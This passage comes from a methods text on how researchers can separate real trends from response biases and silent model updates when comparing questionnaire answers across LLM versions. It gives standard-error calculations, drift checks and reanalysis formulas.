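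An interaction shows that a bias has changed, but the trend may still be real. Finding no interaction is useful evidence only if the estimate is precise. If the trend is −0.4 and the interaction's margin of error runs from −0.1 to +0.1, a large change in position pull is unlikely, but a margin from −0.7 to +0.7 would not rule one out.

To calculate these margins, the researcher can resample the items, as Huang does with the moral dilemmas. Treating the 4,800 replies as independent would make the result look far too certain, because 80 of them concern each item. If the true change varies between items with a standard deviation of τ, and single replies to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average change is

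√((τ² + 2σ² / (forms × repeats)) / items)

The table uses τ = 0.5, σ = 0.6 and four forms.

| Items | Repeats | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 480 | 0.085 |
| 60 | 10 | 4,800 | 0.067 |
| 60 | 100 | 48,000 | 0.065 |
| 120 | 5 | 4,800 | 0.049 |

Increasing the number of repeats from 10 to 100 barely improves the estimate, but doubling the number of items and halving the repeats improves it with the same total number of answers. Ten repeats are still worthwhile if the researcher wants to report results for individual items or average their log-odds.

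The design cannot distinguish a real change in the strength of answers from a change in how much the model avoids the ends of the list, because "Strongly agree" and "Strongly disagree" are at the ends in all four forms. The answers of a newer version that avoids the ends would move towards the midpoint in every cell, which looks like a real trend whenever the older version leaned to one side. The researcher should therefore also score the replies as plain agreement or disagreement and estimate k across the items.

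### Hosted models can change during the study

A developer can change a model it hosts without changing the model's name. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) measured how much this matters over 30 days in September and October 2026. Five chatbot configurations, accessed through their public websites, rated 40 actions of US presidents from −5 to +5 twice a day.

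Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for the Claude and Gemini configurations, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes this increase mainly to the order of the actions in the prompt, which stayed the same within a day but changed overnight. News is an unlikely cause, because the actions were at least months old and the increase appeared in every configuration. After the first day, the differences grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points over the next 24 days, except in Mistral.

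Vasilyev also found three changes in the services that shifted the ratings with little or no visible sign in the interface. Mistral's answers changed mid-month, along with its chat interface, and stayed different. Claude Sonnet 5 answered differently on the days when it gave a later date for the end of its training data. Claude Opus 5 was markedly more neutral on five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5. Measuring Opus 5 only on those days would have given an unusual baseline for comparison with its successor.

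An earlier project, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), queried twelve models almost every day. According to Vasilyev, it found both gradual drift and sudden shifts, some of which matched no known update. Most of the paper's own analysis pools data from the whole period to study other questions.

An application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts directly to a model, avoids some of the hidden settings of a chat website but does not guarantee that the model stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months, using 248,400 API calls. One model had the same identifier a year later, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. It still invested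 more in founders from elite universities, but the gap was about four fifths of its original size.

A researcher can detect such changes by repeating some of the first day's cells on the last day. Repeating 12 items on all four forms, five times for each version, takes 480 calls, a tenth of the main budget. With σ = 0.6, ten original replies per cell and five new ones, the change in a version's average has a standard error of about 0.05, so a drift of 0.1 would be just large enough to detect. If one version has drifted by about as much as the supposed trend, the comparison is not usable. The researcher should also save the identifier, date, settings and complete reply of every call, since a summary score cannot show which forms or items changed.

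### When the older version is no longer available

Researchers often want to compare a new model version with one they can no longer query. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, the developers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the API used for the study. Developers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, but in both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less notice than they had promised.

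Saved answers can make up for part of the loss. If the older study kept the answer to every item, a researcher can average the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately and use the formulas of Meyer and colleagues. Suppose the older version averaged 3.9 on forward-keyed items and 3.1 on reverse-keyed ones before reverse-scoring, and the newer version averages 3.5 and 2.7 on the same form:

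older: trait = 3 + (3.9 − 3.1) / 2 = 3.4, bias = (3.9 + 3.1) / 2 − 3 = 0.5

newer: trait = 3 + (3.5 − 2.7) / 2 = 3.4, bias = (3.5 + 2.7) / 2 − 3 = 0.1

The score on the forward-keyed items fell by 0.4, but the estimated trait did not change. This reanalysis needs no new calls to the older version. It can't show whether the older bias came from acquiescence, position or labels, and it depends on the two sets of items measuring the same trait in both versions. Aksoy et al. and Weber et al. have made their outputs public, so the reanalysis is possible for at least two of the published trends.

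If only total scores survive, the false-trend formula can still show how large a change in bias would be needed to explain the whole result:

required change in bias = reported change / (1 − 2r)

If no items are reverse-keyed, a 0.3-point drop in an additive bias is enough to produce a reported fall of 0.3 points. If 40 per cent are, the bias would have to drop by 1.5 points, which is very large on a five-point scale, so the reported fall is much harder to dismiss as the effect of such a bias. If half are, no change in an additive bias can explain the fall, although compression and milder answers still can.

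The researcher can also give the newer version both the original form and the crossed forms. If its score varies by 0.6 points between forms and the reported trend is 0.2, the trend is doubtful, because the older version may have been just as sensitive. If the score barely varies, the test is less informative, since the older version could still have had a strong bias.

Future comparisons are easier to protect from these biases. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for systems that question models daily or weekly on a wide range of topics, because researchers usually can't recover past answers. For questionnaires, a smaller step is to run the crossed design on both the old and new versions each time a new one appears, while the old one is still available. Researchers can then add up the changes. If one comparison gives −0.2 and the next gives −0.1, the estimated change over both releases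 is −0.3. The errors also accumulate, so three comparisons with independent standard errors of 0.07 give a total with a standard error of 0.12.

An open-weight model is a useful fixed reference in every round because a researcher who keeps a copy of its parameters can run exactly the same model years later. If the reference model's score changes between rounds, the cause must be in the prompts, the software or the scoring, and it may have affected the hosted models' scores too.
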